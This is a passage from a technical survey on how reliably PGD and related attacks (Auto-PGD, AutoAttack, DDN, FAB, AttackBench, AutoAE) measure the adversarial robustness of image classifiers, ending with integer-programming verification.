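Two things could explain why 20 restarts lowered accuracy by almost 3 points when 100,000 restarts produced such narrow clusters of loss. A narrow cluster can still include losses on both sides of the threshold for an error, so that some runs fool the network and others narrowly fail. Five images are also a very small sample. If 3% of images had rare but much higher peaks, a random sample of five would include none of those images 86% of the time.

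### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

If 100,000 random starts all lead to about the same loss, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 100,000 random starts lead to a higher loss. But this doesn't show how much higher the loss at such a rarely reached maximum could be, or how easily a different method could reach it.

In high dimensions, a peak can be easy to describe and still almost impossible to reach from a random start. Suppose a perturbation in an L2 ball with ε = 1 adds

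−0.43δ₂ + 2δ₂² + δ₂³

to the loss. There are two local maxima, 2.57 at δ₂ = 1 and 1.43 at δ₂ = −1. The slope changes sign at δ₂ = 0.1, so an attacker who starts above 0.1 climbs to the higher maximum and one who starts below it climbs to the lower.

In two dimensions, about 44% of random starts lead to the higher maximum. In 3,072 dimensions, a random point typically has a component of only about 0.018 along any one axis, and roughly one start in 70 million has δ₂ above 0.1. A researcher who ran PGD 100,000 times would almost certainly see every run end at 1.43, even though the true maximum is 80% higher.

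This loss is an invented example. It shows that a narrow cluster can mislead, not that it does so on trained networks.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found a similar problem in trained networks, again in the L-infinity ball. They studied defences that need little compute and act on a network's logits, the raw class scores. Clean logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to different unperturbed images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits. Their histograms of 10,000 PGD runs show that, for some MNIST images, PGD finds an adversarial example only from a good starting point.

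An MNIST network trained with clean logit pairing kept 62.4% accuracy under the default PGD attack, one run of 40 small steps. One run of 200 much larger steps lowered this to 29.1%, and 10,000 such runs lowered it to 4.1%. An adversarially trained network held up far better, with accuracies of 95.2%, 92.7% and 88.0% under the same three attacks. Even on that network, the default attack fooled only about a third of the images that the strongest one fooled.

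Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, explain that PGD succeeds only if it starts in the basin of attraction of an adversarial example, the region from which the search climbs to that example. On MNIST with L-infinity attacks, they found that PGD's success rate fell sharply when the smallest adversarial perturbation was almost as large as the maximum allowed.

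When adding steps to PGD no longer lowers a model's accuracy, adding restarts still might, and vice versa. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, a 2019 paper on L-infinity defences, includes an example. Its CIFAR-10 model had 57.4% accuracy under the standard attack and 57.2% under a single run of 100 steps, but accuracy fell to 52.9% when Mosbach ran 100 steps from 1,000 random starts on 1,000 test images. Sampling error on that many images is about 1.6 points, so it is unlikely to account for the whole drop.

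If an attack is badly tuned, measured accuracy can also level off over repeated restarts at a value that is far too high. *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing* (2019) reports that accuracy on a logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 model levelled off after nine restarts, and treats this as support for the defence. Mosbach and colleagues trained their own logit-squeezed CIFAR-10 network, which had 27.0% accuracy under a 10-step attack. Raising the step size and taking 400 steps reduced this to 7.0% without any restarts, and using 100 restarts reduced it further to 1.7%.

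The number of steps needed also varies between models. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) found that a related defence produced a bumpier loss surface, on which PGD took more steps to converge, but that this did not make the network more robust. By contrast, *MemLoss* (2025) found that extra steps and restarts barely lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model under L-infinity attacks. This supports the paper's conclusion that the attack was close to its full potential, if "potential" means the most this particular attack can do.

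### Longer L2 attacks on current models

Later work has repeated parts of the 2017 study. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* traced one 20-step L-infinity run for each of 3,000 Fashion-MNIST images per model, and the average loss again levelled off before the last step. It did so even on a model whose gradients changed direction sharply at the start of the attack, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.20 between successive gradients. But a single run per image can't show whether runs from different starts reach similar losses.

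Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide much more direct evidence about L2 attacks in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*. They tested 42 pretrained image encoders, including vision transformers and CLIP models, and trained a linear classifier on top of each to recognise 100 ImageNet classes. The L2 budget ε was 0.25. They used PGD to lower the correct class's score relative to that of the wrong class that scored highest on the unperturbed image. For each image, they ran it from five starts with steps of ε/4 and from five more with steps of ε/10, then kept the best result.

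Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 200 made the attack much stronger on many models. For the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the share of initially correct images that survived the attack fell from 60.1% to 8.4%. A separate run with 500 steps left 5.9%. Between 10 and 200 steps, the surviving share fell by at least 10 percentage points on 29 of the 42 encoders, including 17 on which it fell by at least 20. It hardly changed on others, such as DINO ViT-S/16, a transformer trained without labels, on which it fell by 2.0 points.

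The unusual objective doesn't explain the result. Huang and colleagues also ran Auto-PGD with cross-entropy under the same L2 budget. Increasing the number of steps from 10 to 100 lowered accuracy from 55.5% to 28.0% on ConvNeXt-Small, but only from 81.6% to 80.5% on DINO ViT-S/16.

Their measurements also show that the contraction guarantee fails on some of these models. They measured how much more 10-step PGD reduced the score difference than a single step did, then divided this by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts. Ignoring pixel limits, the one-step bounds imply that this fraction is at most κ, the ratio that must stay below 1/2 for the guarantee to hold. The median fraction for ViT-B/16 was 0.68, so the condition fails for at least half of its images. The median for DINO ViT-S/16 was 0.16, which is compatible with the condition but doesn't prove that it holds.

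This fraction predicted well which models would lose the most accuracy under a longer attack, with a rank correlation of 0.81 across the 42 encoders. The survival rate after 10 steps did not predict it (correlation −0.006). An evaluator who sees high accuracy under a short L2 attack therefore can't tell whether the model is robust or the attack is unfinished. The evaluator can find out with little compute by checking how much the later steps added to the first one.

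Most of these encoders had no adversarial training. Huang and colleagues chose a small budget so that many images would survive the short attack, which makes the results especially sensitive to the attack's quality. Under a larger budget, ordinary models fail on almost every image after only a few steps, so the short attack's weakness no longer affects the accuracy figures.

The study also included four encoders built to be robust, and none of them lost any accuracy when PGD steps increased from 10 to 200. This fits the expectation that PGD converges faster on such models, but doesn't show it. When median margins were divided by the reduction that a linear approximation predicts, the robust encoders' values were higher than those of matching ordinary encoders by 4 to 39. So few images were near the threshold that a mediocre attack could have given the same accuracy as a perfect one.

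### Running PGD until it repeats itself

*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, by Doldo, Everett and colleagues, tests much longer PGD runs against strong defences. They attacked 12 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended networks, in the L-infinity ball. Each attack started from the unperturbed image and took up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4.

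When the attack succeeded, it took a median of 3 steps on 11 of the models and 2 on the remaining one. The averages ranged from about 3 to 8 steps because a few images took much longer.

When the attack failed, it often cycled through the same perturbations. Suppose the best value for one coordinate lies strictly between −ε and ε. A sign step always moves that coordinate by exactly α, so it can jump past the best value, jump back and continue indefinitely. In fixed-step PGD, the current perturbation fully determines the next one, so once a run returns to an earlier perturbation, it repeats the same sequence forever. Doldo and colleagues used this to stop runs early without changing their outcome.

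On eight of the 12 models, the median unsuccessful run stopped after 33 to 88 steps. On two models, it took several hundred steps, and on two CIFAR-100 models most runs had not repeated themselves after 1,000. Once a run repeats itself, further steps of the same size are useless, but it may not have reached a maximum, since smaller steps might still raise the loss.

Exact cycles should be much rarer in the L2 ball. Unlike a sign step, an L2 step moves a coordinate less as its share of the gradient shrinks toward zero, so L2 PGD can settle at a well-behaved maximum on the ball's surface even with a fixed step size. The cycling results are therefore weak evidence about how long an L2 attack should run.

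These L-infinity attacks had converged by the usual checks. On the seven CIFAR models, increasing the number of steps from 500 to 1,000 lowered accuracy by at most 0.09 points. Early stopping saved some steps, and using those for new random starts lowered accuracy by at most 0.34 points.

Yet the attacks still missed some adversarial examples. RobustBench evaluates models with a set of different attacks, and fixed-step PGD came within 1 point of its robust accuracy on four of the five ImageNet models. The gaps were up to 3 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7 on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, the results of repeated PGD runs could therefore agree to within a fraction of a point even though PGD missed adversarial examples that other attacks found for several percent of images. One likely reason is that every restart maximises cross-entropy as a surrogate loss, so they all miss the adversarial examples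 that this loss does not lead to.

### A puzzling comparison with Auto-PGD

Doldo and colleagues also compared fixed-step PGD with Auto-PGD, which adapts its step size. Both attacks maximised cross-entropy. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

| Model | Dataset | PGD, up to 500 steps | PGD with new starts | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving-EDM | CIFAR-100 | 45.02 | 45.03 | 56.48 |
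| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-100 | 38.93 | 38.68 | 38.46 |
| WRN-70-16 | CIFAR-100 | 48.19 | 47.85 | 48.41 |
| Improving-TRADES | CIFAR-100 | 40.30 | 40.33 | 51.01 |
| Carmon et al. | CIFAR-10 | 62.02 | 61.92 | 69.35 |
| XCiT-L12 | CIFAR-10 | 59.05 | 58.78 | 70.09 |
| R18-DDPM | CIFAR-10 | 59.61 | 59.34 | 58.38 |

Fixed-step PGD was stronger than Auto-PGD on five of the seven models, by 7 to 12 points on four of them. Doldo and colleagues take this as evidence that plain PGD is often the more powerful attack. But their result for the Carmon et al. model conflicts with Croce and Hein's AutoAttack paper, where Auto-PGD reduced the same model's accuracy to 61.74%. That is 7.6 points lower than Doldo and colleagues' figure for Auto-PGD, and slightly lower than their figure for fixed-step PGD.

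Several explanations for Auto-PGD's poor results look unlikely. Doldo and colleagues suggest that Auto-PGD may do worse on newer architectures without tuning, but the Carmon et al. model dates from 2019 and Croce and Hein had already tested it. Architecture alone can't explain the results, because Auto-PGD did well on the CIFAR-100 version of XCiT-L12 and very badly on the CIFAR-10 version. A wrong budget or step limit shared by all seven runs should have weakened all seven results, but three look normal.

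The number of steps is also unclear. The paper describes Auto-PGD as using 500 iterations with five random restarts, but reports 3,467,500 iterations on the surviving images for the Carmon et al. model. That is 500 for each of 6,935 images, which fits five runs of 100 steps or one run of 500, but not five runs of 500. A shorter attack alone probably wouldn't explain the gap, since fixed-step PGD gained only 0.01 points on this model when its iteration limit doubled from 500 to 1,000.

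A fault in how some of the Auto-PGD runs were set up or scored seems more likely, though it can't be identified from the published numbers. A good test would be to rerun Auto-PGD on the Carmon et al. model and compare the outcomes image by image. On the three models without a suspicious gap, the two attacks differ by at most 1.23 points, and Auto-PGD is stronger on two of them.

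## Comparisons of PGD with stronger attacks

Many runs of PGD can agree and still miss the same adversarial examples, so the best check is to attack the same model with a different kind of attack. In published comparisons on adversarially trained models in the L2 ball, the strongest attacks lower accuracy by 0.1 to 3.2 points more than one 100-step PGD run with cross-entropy loss. Most of that gain comes from targeting several wrong classes in turn, while better step sizes and extra restarts add almost nothing.

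### How Auto-PGD moves

Besides adjusting its step size, Auto-PGD adds momentum to PGD. In the L2 ball, Croce and Hein first take an ordinary step and then mix it with the previous move:

z = P(δ + η · g / ‖g‖₂),

δ_new = P(δ + 0.75(z − δ) + 0.25(δ − δ_prev)).

Here P projects back onto the allowed set, η is the current step size, and δ_prev is the perturbation one step earlier. Mixing in the previous move damps zigzags. For example, if the last move was (0.4, −0.2) and the ordinary step would be (0.4, 0.2), the combined move is (0.4, 0.1). The first coordinate is unchanged, while the second, which had switched sign, is halved.

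Auto-PGD starts with a step size η of 2ε and can change it only at preset checkpoints, which in a 100-step run come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves η if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the previous checkpoint raised the loss, or if η didn't change at the previous checkpoint and the best loss hasn't improved since. After a halving, the search resumes from the best perturbation so far. If the search keeps stalling, η can fall to ε/64 within the run.

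The checkpoints scale with the total number of steps, so the user has to fix that number in advance. In a 10-step run, the first checkpoint comes after step 3, so the first three steps are each as long as the ball's diameter.

Setting the step size automatically, as Auto-PGD does, makes PGD slightly stronger in the L-infinity ball. Croce and Hein ran six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 models, combining three step sizes with and without momentum. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The models' average accuracy was 54.00% under Auto-PGD and 54.84% under the fixed-step version that was most often the best of the six.

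For L2-bounded attacks, the choice between PGD and Auto-PGD hardly matters. On five CIFAR-10 models with ε = 0.5, plain PGD with its best fixed step size came within 0.05 points of Auto-PGD and was slightly stronger on two of the models. Even with its worst step size, PGD was at most 0.16 points weaker. On an ImageNet model with ε = 3, the worst step size made it 0.4 points weaker. These gaps are much smaller than the 7 to 12 points that Doldo and colleagues reported for L-infinity attacks.

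The two norms differ most clearly at a step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein tested two ResNet-50 networks from the same software library, one trained for each norm. Increasing the step size from ε/4 to 2ε made plain PGD 1.40 points weaker in the L-infinity ball and 0.07 points stronger in the L2 ball. This happens because the L-infinity ball is a cube, and a sign step of 2ε moves every coordinate to its limit from anywhere inside it, so the attack can only move between corners. In the L2 ball, a long step followed by rescaling mostly points the perturbation along the current gradient. This is close to the update that provably converges when the loss is smooth enough.

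The Frank–Wolfe method, which one version of the GAMA attack uses to save steps, is closer still to that update. In the L2 ball it sets

δ_new = (1 − γ)δ + γ · εg / ‖g‖₂,

for some γ between 0 and 1. The result is an average of two perturbations in the ball, so it needs no projection. With γ = 1, it is exactly the update from the contraction proof. On a nearly linear loss, such steps should therefore need very few repetitions, though so should PGD with a large step size.

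### A loss that ignores scale

Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by 1,000 leaves its predictions unchanged, but it can make an attack that uses cross-entropy fail, because the probabilities of the wrong classes round to zero and so does the gradient. Normalising the gradient helps when it is tiny, but not when it is exactly zero.

Croce and Hein's remedy is the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. Write z_y for the score of the correct class and z₍₁₎, z₍₂₎, z₍₃₎ and so on for all the scores from highest to lowest. Then

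DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. Dividing by another difference of scores keeps the loss the same when all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. If the scores are 5, 4 and 1 and the first class is correct, the loss is −1/4, as it is for scores of 5,000, 4,000 and 1,000. Like the plain margin loss, DLR is positive only when the model misclassifies the input.

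The DLR loss mainly prevents attack failures on badly scaled models. Across the L-infinity models, the plain margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. On the L2 models, Croce and Hein call the differences between losses marginal.

### Why aiming at several classes helps

An untargeted attack can fail by moving towards the wrong class. Suppose the correct class scores 1 higher than class A and 2 higher than class B. Moving in one direction closes the gap to A by 1 per unit of distance, and moving in a perpendicular direction closes the gap to B by 5 per unit. With ε = 0.5, moving as far as possible towards A still leaves a gap of 0.5. But moving the same distance towards B closes that gap by 2.5, which is enough to make the model misclassify the input.

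An attack on the margin loss starts at the centre, where A is the closest rival, so the gradient points towards A. The attack climbs to (0.5, 0), a local maximum, and stays there. B becomes the closest rival only when b exceeds 0.2 + a/5. In 3,072 dimensions, a random start almost never gets that far along one axis, so extra restarts don't help.

The untargeted DLR loss does even worse at first. At the centre its gradient is (0.5, −1.25), which points mostly away from B, because lowering the third-highest score raises the ratio. Cross-entropy weights each rival by its probability, so here its gradient points mainly towards B and the attack succeeds. If all the scores were ten times larger, A's probability would be much larger than B's and cross-entropy would fail too.

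Targeting removes the problem. The attacker picks a wrong class t, maximises that class's score relative to the correct one, and repeats this for other classes. Nothing is lost by splitting the problem up, because

max over δ of [ max over t of (z_t − z_y) ] = max over t of [ max over δ of (z_t − z_y) ].

Each problem on the right has a single target class, so other wrong classes can't divert the attack. Croce and Hein use a targeted form of DLR, with numerator z_y − z_t and denominator z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2. They run it against the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, which covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 999 on ImageNet.

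With so many classes, the highest-scoring ones may not be the easiest targets. If the scores are nearly linear, the distance to the boundary with class t is about (z_y − z_t) divided by the norm of its gradient. In the example, this distance is 1 for A and 0.4 for B, so an attack should try B first even though B has the lower score. The MALT attack ranks its targets by this estimate.

### AutoAttack's L2 results

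AutoAttack combines four attacks and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

- one Auto-PGD run with cross-entropy;
- Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, against nine classes;
- the minimum-norm attack FAB, also against nine classes;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the model's scores but no gradients, with 5,000 queries.

The table gives the robust accuracy, in percent, of six adversarially robust models that Croce and Hein tested in the L2 ball. Each model is labelled with its first author's name. The first five are CIFAR-10 models with ε = 0.5, and the last is an ImageNet model with ε = 3. The attacks in the middle columns are all versions of Auto-PGD. Each gradient-based run takes 100 steps.

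| Model | Cross-entropy, 1 run | Cross-entropy, 5 runs | Margin, 5 runs | DLR, 5 runs | Targeted DLR, 9 classes | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augustin | 74.70 | 74.65 | 74.49 | 74.94 | 72.91 | 72.91 |
| Engstrom | 69.62 | 69.60 | 70.06 | 70.20 | 69.24 | 69.24 |
| Rice | 68.58 | 68.53 | 68.71 | 68.95 | 67.68 | 67.68 |
| Rony | 66.59 | 66.57 | 66.99 | 67.02 | 66.44 | 66.44 |
| Ding | 66.21 | 66.19 | 66.54 | 66.53 | 66.09 | 66.09 |
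| Engstrom, ImageNet | 31.5 | 31.5 | 30.7 | 30.9 | 28.3 | 28.3 |

On the five CIFAR-10 models, the gap between a single cross-entropy run and the full set is 0.12 to 1.79 percentage points, which meets the standard of one or two points. On the ImageNet model, the gap is 3.2 points, or 32 of the 1,000 test images. The sampling error is about 1.1 points either way, so this model probably fails the standard.

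A gap in accuracy looks larger as a share of the images that an attack can break. AutoAttack broke 18.17% of the test images on the Augustin model, and the single run missed about one in ten of those. The single run missed about one in 180 of the images that AutoAttack broke on the Ding model, and about one in eight on ImageNet.

In the table, four extra restarts, or 400 more steps, lowered accuracy by at most 0.05 points. Replacing cross-entropy with the margin loss lowered accuracy by 0.16 points on the Augustin model and 0.8 on ImageNet, but weakened the attack on the other four. Replacing untargeted DLR with targeted DLR lowered accuracy by 0.44 to 2.03 points on CIFAR-10 and by 2.6 on ImageNet. The targeted attack used 900 steps and the untargeted one 500, but the extra steps are unlikely to explain the gain, since restarts helped so little.

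The last two columns are identical because, on all six models, the cross-entropy run, FAB and Square Attack broke no image that the targeted attack didn't also break. The other attacks are included for models on which gradients or a particular loss fail.

The margin column supports the stronger conclusion that PGD's search can miss the global maximum. The true maximum of the margin loss is positive whenever an adversarial example exists, so the choice of loss can't explain a failure to find one, though it can with cross-entropy. On the Augustin model, five 100-step runs with the margin loss left accuracy 1.58 points above AutoAttack's. Auto-PGD therefore failed to find the global maximum in five attempts for at least 158 of the 10,000 images, and for at least 24 of 1,000 on ImageNet. The shortfall in loss may be small on these images, but it was enough for Auto-PGD to miss an adversarial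 example.

PGD seems closer to the best attack in the L2 ball than in the L-infinity ball, at least on CIFAR-10. Two ResNet-50 networks from the same library allow a fairly clean comparison. A single PGD run with cross-entropy loss missed 6.5% of the images that AutoAttack broke on the L-infinity model and 1.8% of those it broke on the L2 model. L2 has no such advantage on the library's ImageNet models, where PGD missed 9.5% for L-infinity and 11.9% for L2.

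All of these attacks ran for 100 steps, so the results support a weaker claim than the usual one about 3 to 20 steps. The best L2 evidence on short attacks is still the study by Huang and colleagues, in which extra steps sharply lowered accuracy on some ordinary encoders attacked with a small budget. On adversarially trained models attacked for 100 steps, the choice of targets matters most. It is still unknown how much more accurate an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model would appear if the L2 attack stopped after 10 steps, although the theory suggests that the difference would be small.

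### Attacks that minimise length

Minimum-norm attacks offer an independent check, because they search along the decision boundary instead of climbing to the highest loss. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues designed one of the simplest for L2, called DDN, in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. It is PGD with a ball that changes size. Each iteration works as follows:

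1. Take a step of length α along the normalised gradient of the cross-entropy.
2. If the previous perturbation fooled the model, shrink the budget ε by 5%. Otherwise, increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to length exactly ε, and clip the pixels to their allowed range.

The budget starts at 1, and α falls smoothly from 1 to 0.01. Near the boundary, the budget alternates between growing and shrinking by 5%, and each pair of changes reduces it by 0.25%, since 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975. At the end, DDN returns the shortest perturbation that fooled the model.

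FMN also uses a budget that grows and shrinks, but works for L0, L1 and L-infinity as well as L2. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and another class as flat, moves towards the nearest point on it, and pulls the search back towards the original image. Its untargeted version needs the gradient of every class score at each step, which is impractical with 1,000 classes, so AutoAttack uses a version that handles one other class at a time.

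Targeted FAB came within 0.3 points of the full AutoAttack on all six L2 models in the table above. It was stronger than the single cross-entropy run on four of them and slightly weaker on the Rony and Ding models. Because two very different searches reach nearly the same accuracy, it is less likely that both are missing many adversarial examples, although they share the same gradients.

Rony and colleagues also found that running DDN for 1,000 iterations instead of 100 shortened the median perturbation on undefended models by only 1.1% on MNIST and 1.2% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On MNIST, the older Carlini–Wagner attack, which balances perturbation length against misclassification with a penalty and has to search for the right weight, used an average of 54,007 gradients per image. DDN came within 5% of that attack's mean perturbation length with 100 gradients per image.

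A method can stop improving before it finds the shortest perturbation. On ImageNet, DDN's median length levelled off at 0.32, while DeepFool, which repeatedly jumps to an estimate of the nearest boundary, reached 0.27 using an average of 41 gradients. One likely cause is that Rony and colleagues rounded every pixel to one of 256 brightness levels at each iteration of DDN. A perturbation of length 0.32 spread evenly over a 299 × 299 image changes each value by only about a sixth of a level, so rounding distorts it severely.

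Combining attacks also revealed a few adversarial examples that DDN alone missed. Rony and colleagues ran Carlini–Wagner, DeepFool and DDN on models that Mądry and colleagues had trained against L-infinity attacks, and kept the shortest perturbation for each image. On CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5, accuracy was 56.9% under DDN alone and 56.1% under all three attacks. On MNIST with a budget of 1.5, accuracy was 69.9% under DDN alone and 67.3% under all three.

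In another comparison, using far more steps did not make the evaluation stronger. The same three attacks, with up to 90,000 steps, left the CIFAR-10 network that Rony and colleagues had trained with DDN at 67.6% accuracy. Croce and Hein later reduced it to 66.59% with a single 100-step cross-entropy run, though rounding may also account for some of the difference.

### AttackBench and the effect of implementation

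AttackBench, the benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, limits every attack to a total of 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. A minimum-norm attack can use these for 1,000 steps. A fixed-budget attack such as PGD has to try different values of ε, so it gets ten runs of about 100 steps each, which makes this another test of 100-step PGD. The benchmark starts at ε = 1, doubles or halves ε until it has one value at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails, and then bisects between them.

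The optimality score is easier to interpret when written in terms of lengths. Let dᵢ be the length that the attack needs on image i, and dᵢ* the shortest length that any attack in the benchmark found. Let ε₀ be the largest of the dᵢ*, and count any dᵢ above ε₀ as ε₀. The score is then

Σ(ε₀ − dᵢ) / Σ(ε₀ − dᵢ*),

summed over the images that the model classifies correctly. If ε₀ is 0.5 and the best perturbations average 0.2, an attack whose perturbations are 10% longer scores about 93%. So a score in the nineties can hide a noticeable difference in length, and it doesn't translate directly into robust accuracy at any one budget.

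Averaged over five CIFAR-10 models, the leading L2 scores are 92.9 for both DDN and Auto-PGD, 92.2 for targeted Auto-PGD and 90.8 for FMN. On four ImageNet models, DDN scores 98.6, targeted Auto-PGD 98.1, FMN 97.1 and Auto-PGD 95.9. The basic iterative method (BIM), which is essentially PGD without a random start, ranks third there with 97.3.

The averages hide large differences between models and between software libraries. The next table gives L2 scores for the five CIFAR-10 models, with the library in brackets.

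| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Trained for unseen attacks | Gradient obfuscation | Adversarial training with data augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDN (Foolbox) | 98.0 | 88.7 | 97.9 | 83.2 | 96.6 |
| Auto-PGD (original) | 97.9 | 81.1 | 96.6 | 92.8 | 96.0 |
| FMN (AdvLib) | 97.5 | 85.2 | 93.7 | 81.2 | 96.4 |
| FAB (AdvLib) | 96.9 | 86.1 | 97.4 | 1.2 | 95.6 |
| BIM (Foolbox) | 97.4 | 71.5 | 95.0 | 82.2 | 95.3 |
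| PGD (Foolbox) | 93.6 | 60.6 | 87.3 | 70.6 | 86.4 |
| PGD (AdvLib) | 78.5 | 19.5 | 75.9 | 70.1 | 29.4 |
| One gradient step (Foolbox) | 45.5 | 45.6 | 25.6 | 38.6 | 35.9 |

BIM scores within 1.3 points of DDN on the undefended and adversarially trained models, but is 17 points behind on the certified defence. FAB nearly matches the best attacks on four models but fails almost completely on the one with obfuscated gradients. A single gradient step does badly on every model, even though the benchmark tries 20 step lengths.

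The choice of library often matters more than the choice of attack. On the adversarially trained model, TorchAttacks' PGD scores 94.9 and AdvLib's scores 29.4. Cinà and colleagues ran every implementation with its default settings, so part of this gap comes from tuning. They traced one case to restarts. ART's Auto-PGD runs five by default instead of one, which uses up the allowance before the attack can try smaller budgets.

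Auto-PGD's results are harder to explain on ImageNet in the L2 ball, where it scores 95.9 in AdvLib's version and 36.2 in the original. Cinà and colleagues point out that AdvLib uses the DLR loss by default and the original uses cross-entropy. But in Croce and Hein's L2 test on ImageNet, accuracy under the two losses differed by only 0.6 points. The loss alone is therefore unlikely to explain a 60-point difference in score, and a problem with how the original version ran seems more plausible.

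Some of the low-ranking scores also don't fit the definition. On the adversarially trained model, TorchAttacks' version of Auto-PGD made no backward passes and succeeded only on the 7.6% of images that the model already got wrong. Its score should be 0, but the published score is 70.9. Scores for implementations that rarely succeed are best ignored, but the attacks in the table above succeeded on at least 92% of images.

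Cinà and colleagues found that nearly all of the best attacks normalise the gradient or use a similar projection, so the size of the gradient doesn't determine the size of the step. None of the attacks that ranked first for any norm used a fixed step size, which agrees with Croce and Hein's L-infinity results. In the L2 ball, the small gap between Auto-PGD and well-tuned PGD suggests that a fixed step size weakens the attack only slightly on most robust models.

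### Building the ensemble automatically

AutoAttack's designers chose its four attacks by judgement, so a different selection might do better. In *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, Liu, Peng and Tang (2022) present AutoAE, an algorithm that selects the attacks automatically. It starts with no attacks and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that fool the model on the most additional images per step. They prove that, on the images used for selection, the resulting ensemble achieves at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the best success rate possible with the same total number of steps.

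For L2, AutoAE selected Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with DLR, and an attack that targets several classes in turn, with at most 1,000 steps in total. It did not select DDN, FAB or the Carlini–Wagner attack, which were also candidates. This is further evidence that varying the losses and targets helps more than changing the search method, at least on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model that guided the selection.

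Liu and colleagues then tested this ensemble on the top 15 L2 defences for CIFAR-10 on the RobustBench leaderboard as of January 2022. The best model kept 82.32% accuracy under AutoAttack and 82.31% under AutoAE. The two ensembles gave identical accuracies on 11 of the 15 models, and on three others accuracy was lower under AutoAE by 0.10 points or less.

The exception is the Rice model, where accuracy is 64.40% under AutoAE and 67.68% under AutoAttack. If this is right, the full AutoAttack missed adversarial examples for 328 test images, and its agreement with other attacks elsewhere is less reassuring than it looks. But there is reason to doubt the result, because AutoAE consists mostly of attacks that AutoAttack also contains, and it gained almost nothing on the other 14 models. The paper includes another surprising result. An ensemble built from the same pool of attacks specifically for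 the leading L-infinity model on CIFAR-10 reportedly reduced that model's accuracy to 46.3%, when both general ensembles had left it above 66%. Rerunning AutoAE on the Rice model and checking the 328 images one by one would settle whether AutoAttack missed them.

### How much another attack can gain

Suppose a model's true robust accuracy in some L2 ball is r, and its accuracy under PGD is r + m. No attack in the same ball can reduce accuracy below r, so no other attack or combination of attacks can reduce it more than m below the PGD result, however long it runs. The same argument applies to loss. If PGD gets within d of the maximum loss on an image, no other perturbation in the ball can produce a loss more than d higher than PGD's.

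The two bounds are separate, so a targeted attack may still improve the measured accuracy while hardly raising the loss.

Comparisons between attacks give only a lower limit on m. For a single 100-step cross-entropy run, m is at least 0.12 points on the Ding model and at least 3.2 points on the ImageNet model. It is larger if AutoAttack also missed some adversarial examples. An upper limit requires a proof that the surviving images have no adversarial examples within the L2 bound.

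Where m is known to be small, a new attack in the same ball has to offer something other than a large drop in accuracy. It might be faster, as DDN is than Carlini–Wagner. It might be more reliable, as the targeted attack was than cross-entropy Auto-PGD on Croce and Hein's deterministic defences, most of which were trained for L-infinity. The targeted attack was always less than 12 points behind the best single attack on each model, while cross-entropy Auto-PGD was up to 89 points behind. A new attack might also use a better objective, which is how targeting improved on cross-entropy.

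A stronger attack might also change the constraint, in which case the bound no longer applies. A perturbation outside the L2 ball can do more damage than any inside it. An attack confined to part of the ball cannot beat the best attack on the whole ball, so the reason to use one must be what a model learns by training against it.

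## Comparisons with exact solvers and certificates

When an attack fails on an image, either the ball contains no adversarial example or the attack missed one. Running more attacks can't prove that none exists, and even AttackBench's reference is only the best result that attacks have found. An exact verifier runs until it either finds an adversarial example or produces a certificate, which is a proof that the ball contains none.

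Certificates give an upper bound on how much an attack overstates robust accuracy. If a model keeps accuracy A under attack and a verifier certifies a share C of the test images, the true robust accuracy lies between C and A, so the overstatement is at most A − C. If the verifier proves every image either robust or vulnerable, we know the overstatement exactly. But nearly all the exact results are for small networks and the L-infinity ball.

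### Turning a ReLU network into an integer program

A ReLU network is linear except where its hidden units switch on or off, so the hard part of the attack problem is deciding which units are on. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* gives each unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. Suppose a unit's input z stays between l and u throughout the ball, with l negative and u positive. Four inequalities then describe its output h = max(z, 0):

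h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ ua, h ≤ z − l(1 − a).

If a = 0, the first and third force h to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. If a = 1, the second and fourth force h to equal z.

The L-infinity limit, −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε for every pixel, is linear too, so the whole problem is a mixed-integer linear program. The L2 limit, δ₁² + … + δ_d² ≤ ε², is quadratic. For L2, Tjeng and colleagues instead minimise the sum of squares, subject to the model making an error, which gives a mixed-integer quadratic program with no extra 0–1 variables.

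The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem convex but allows outputs the network can't produce. For example, with l = −1 and u = 2, a unit whose input is 0 outputs 0 in the network, but the relaxed problem allows any output up to 2/3. If no wrong class can win even in the relaxed problem, the image has a certificate. Otherwise the solver picks a unit, treats a = 0 and a = 1 as separate cases, and continues splitting.

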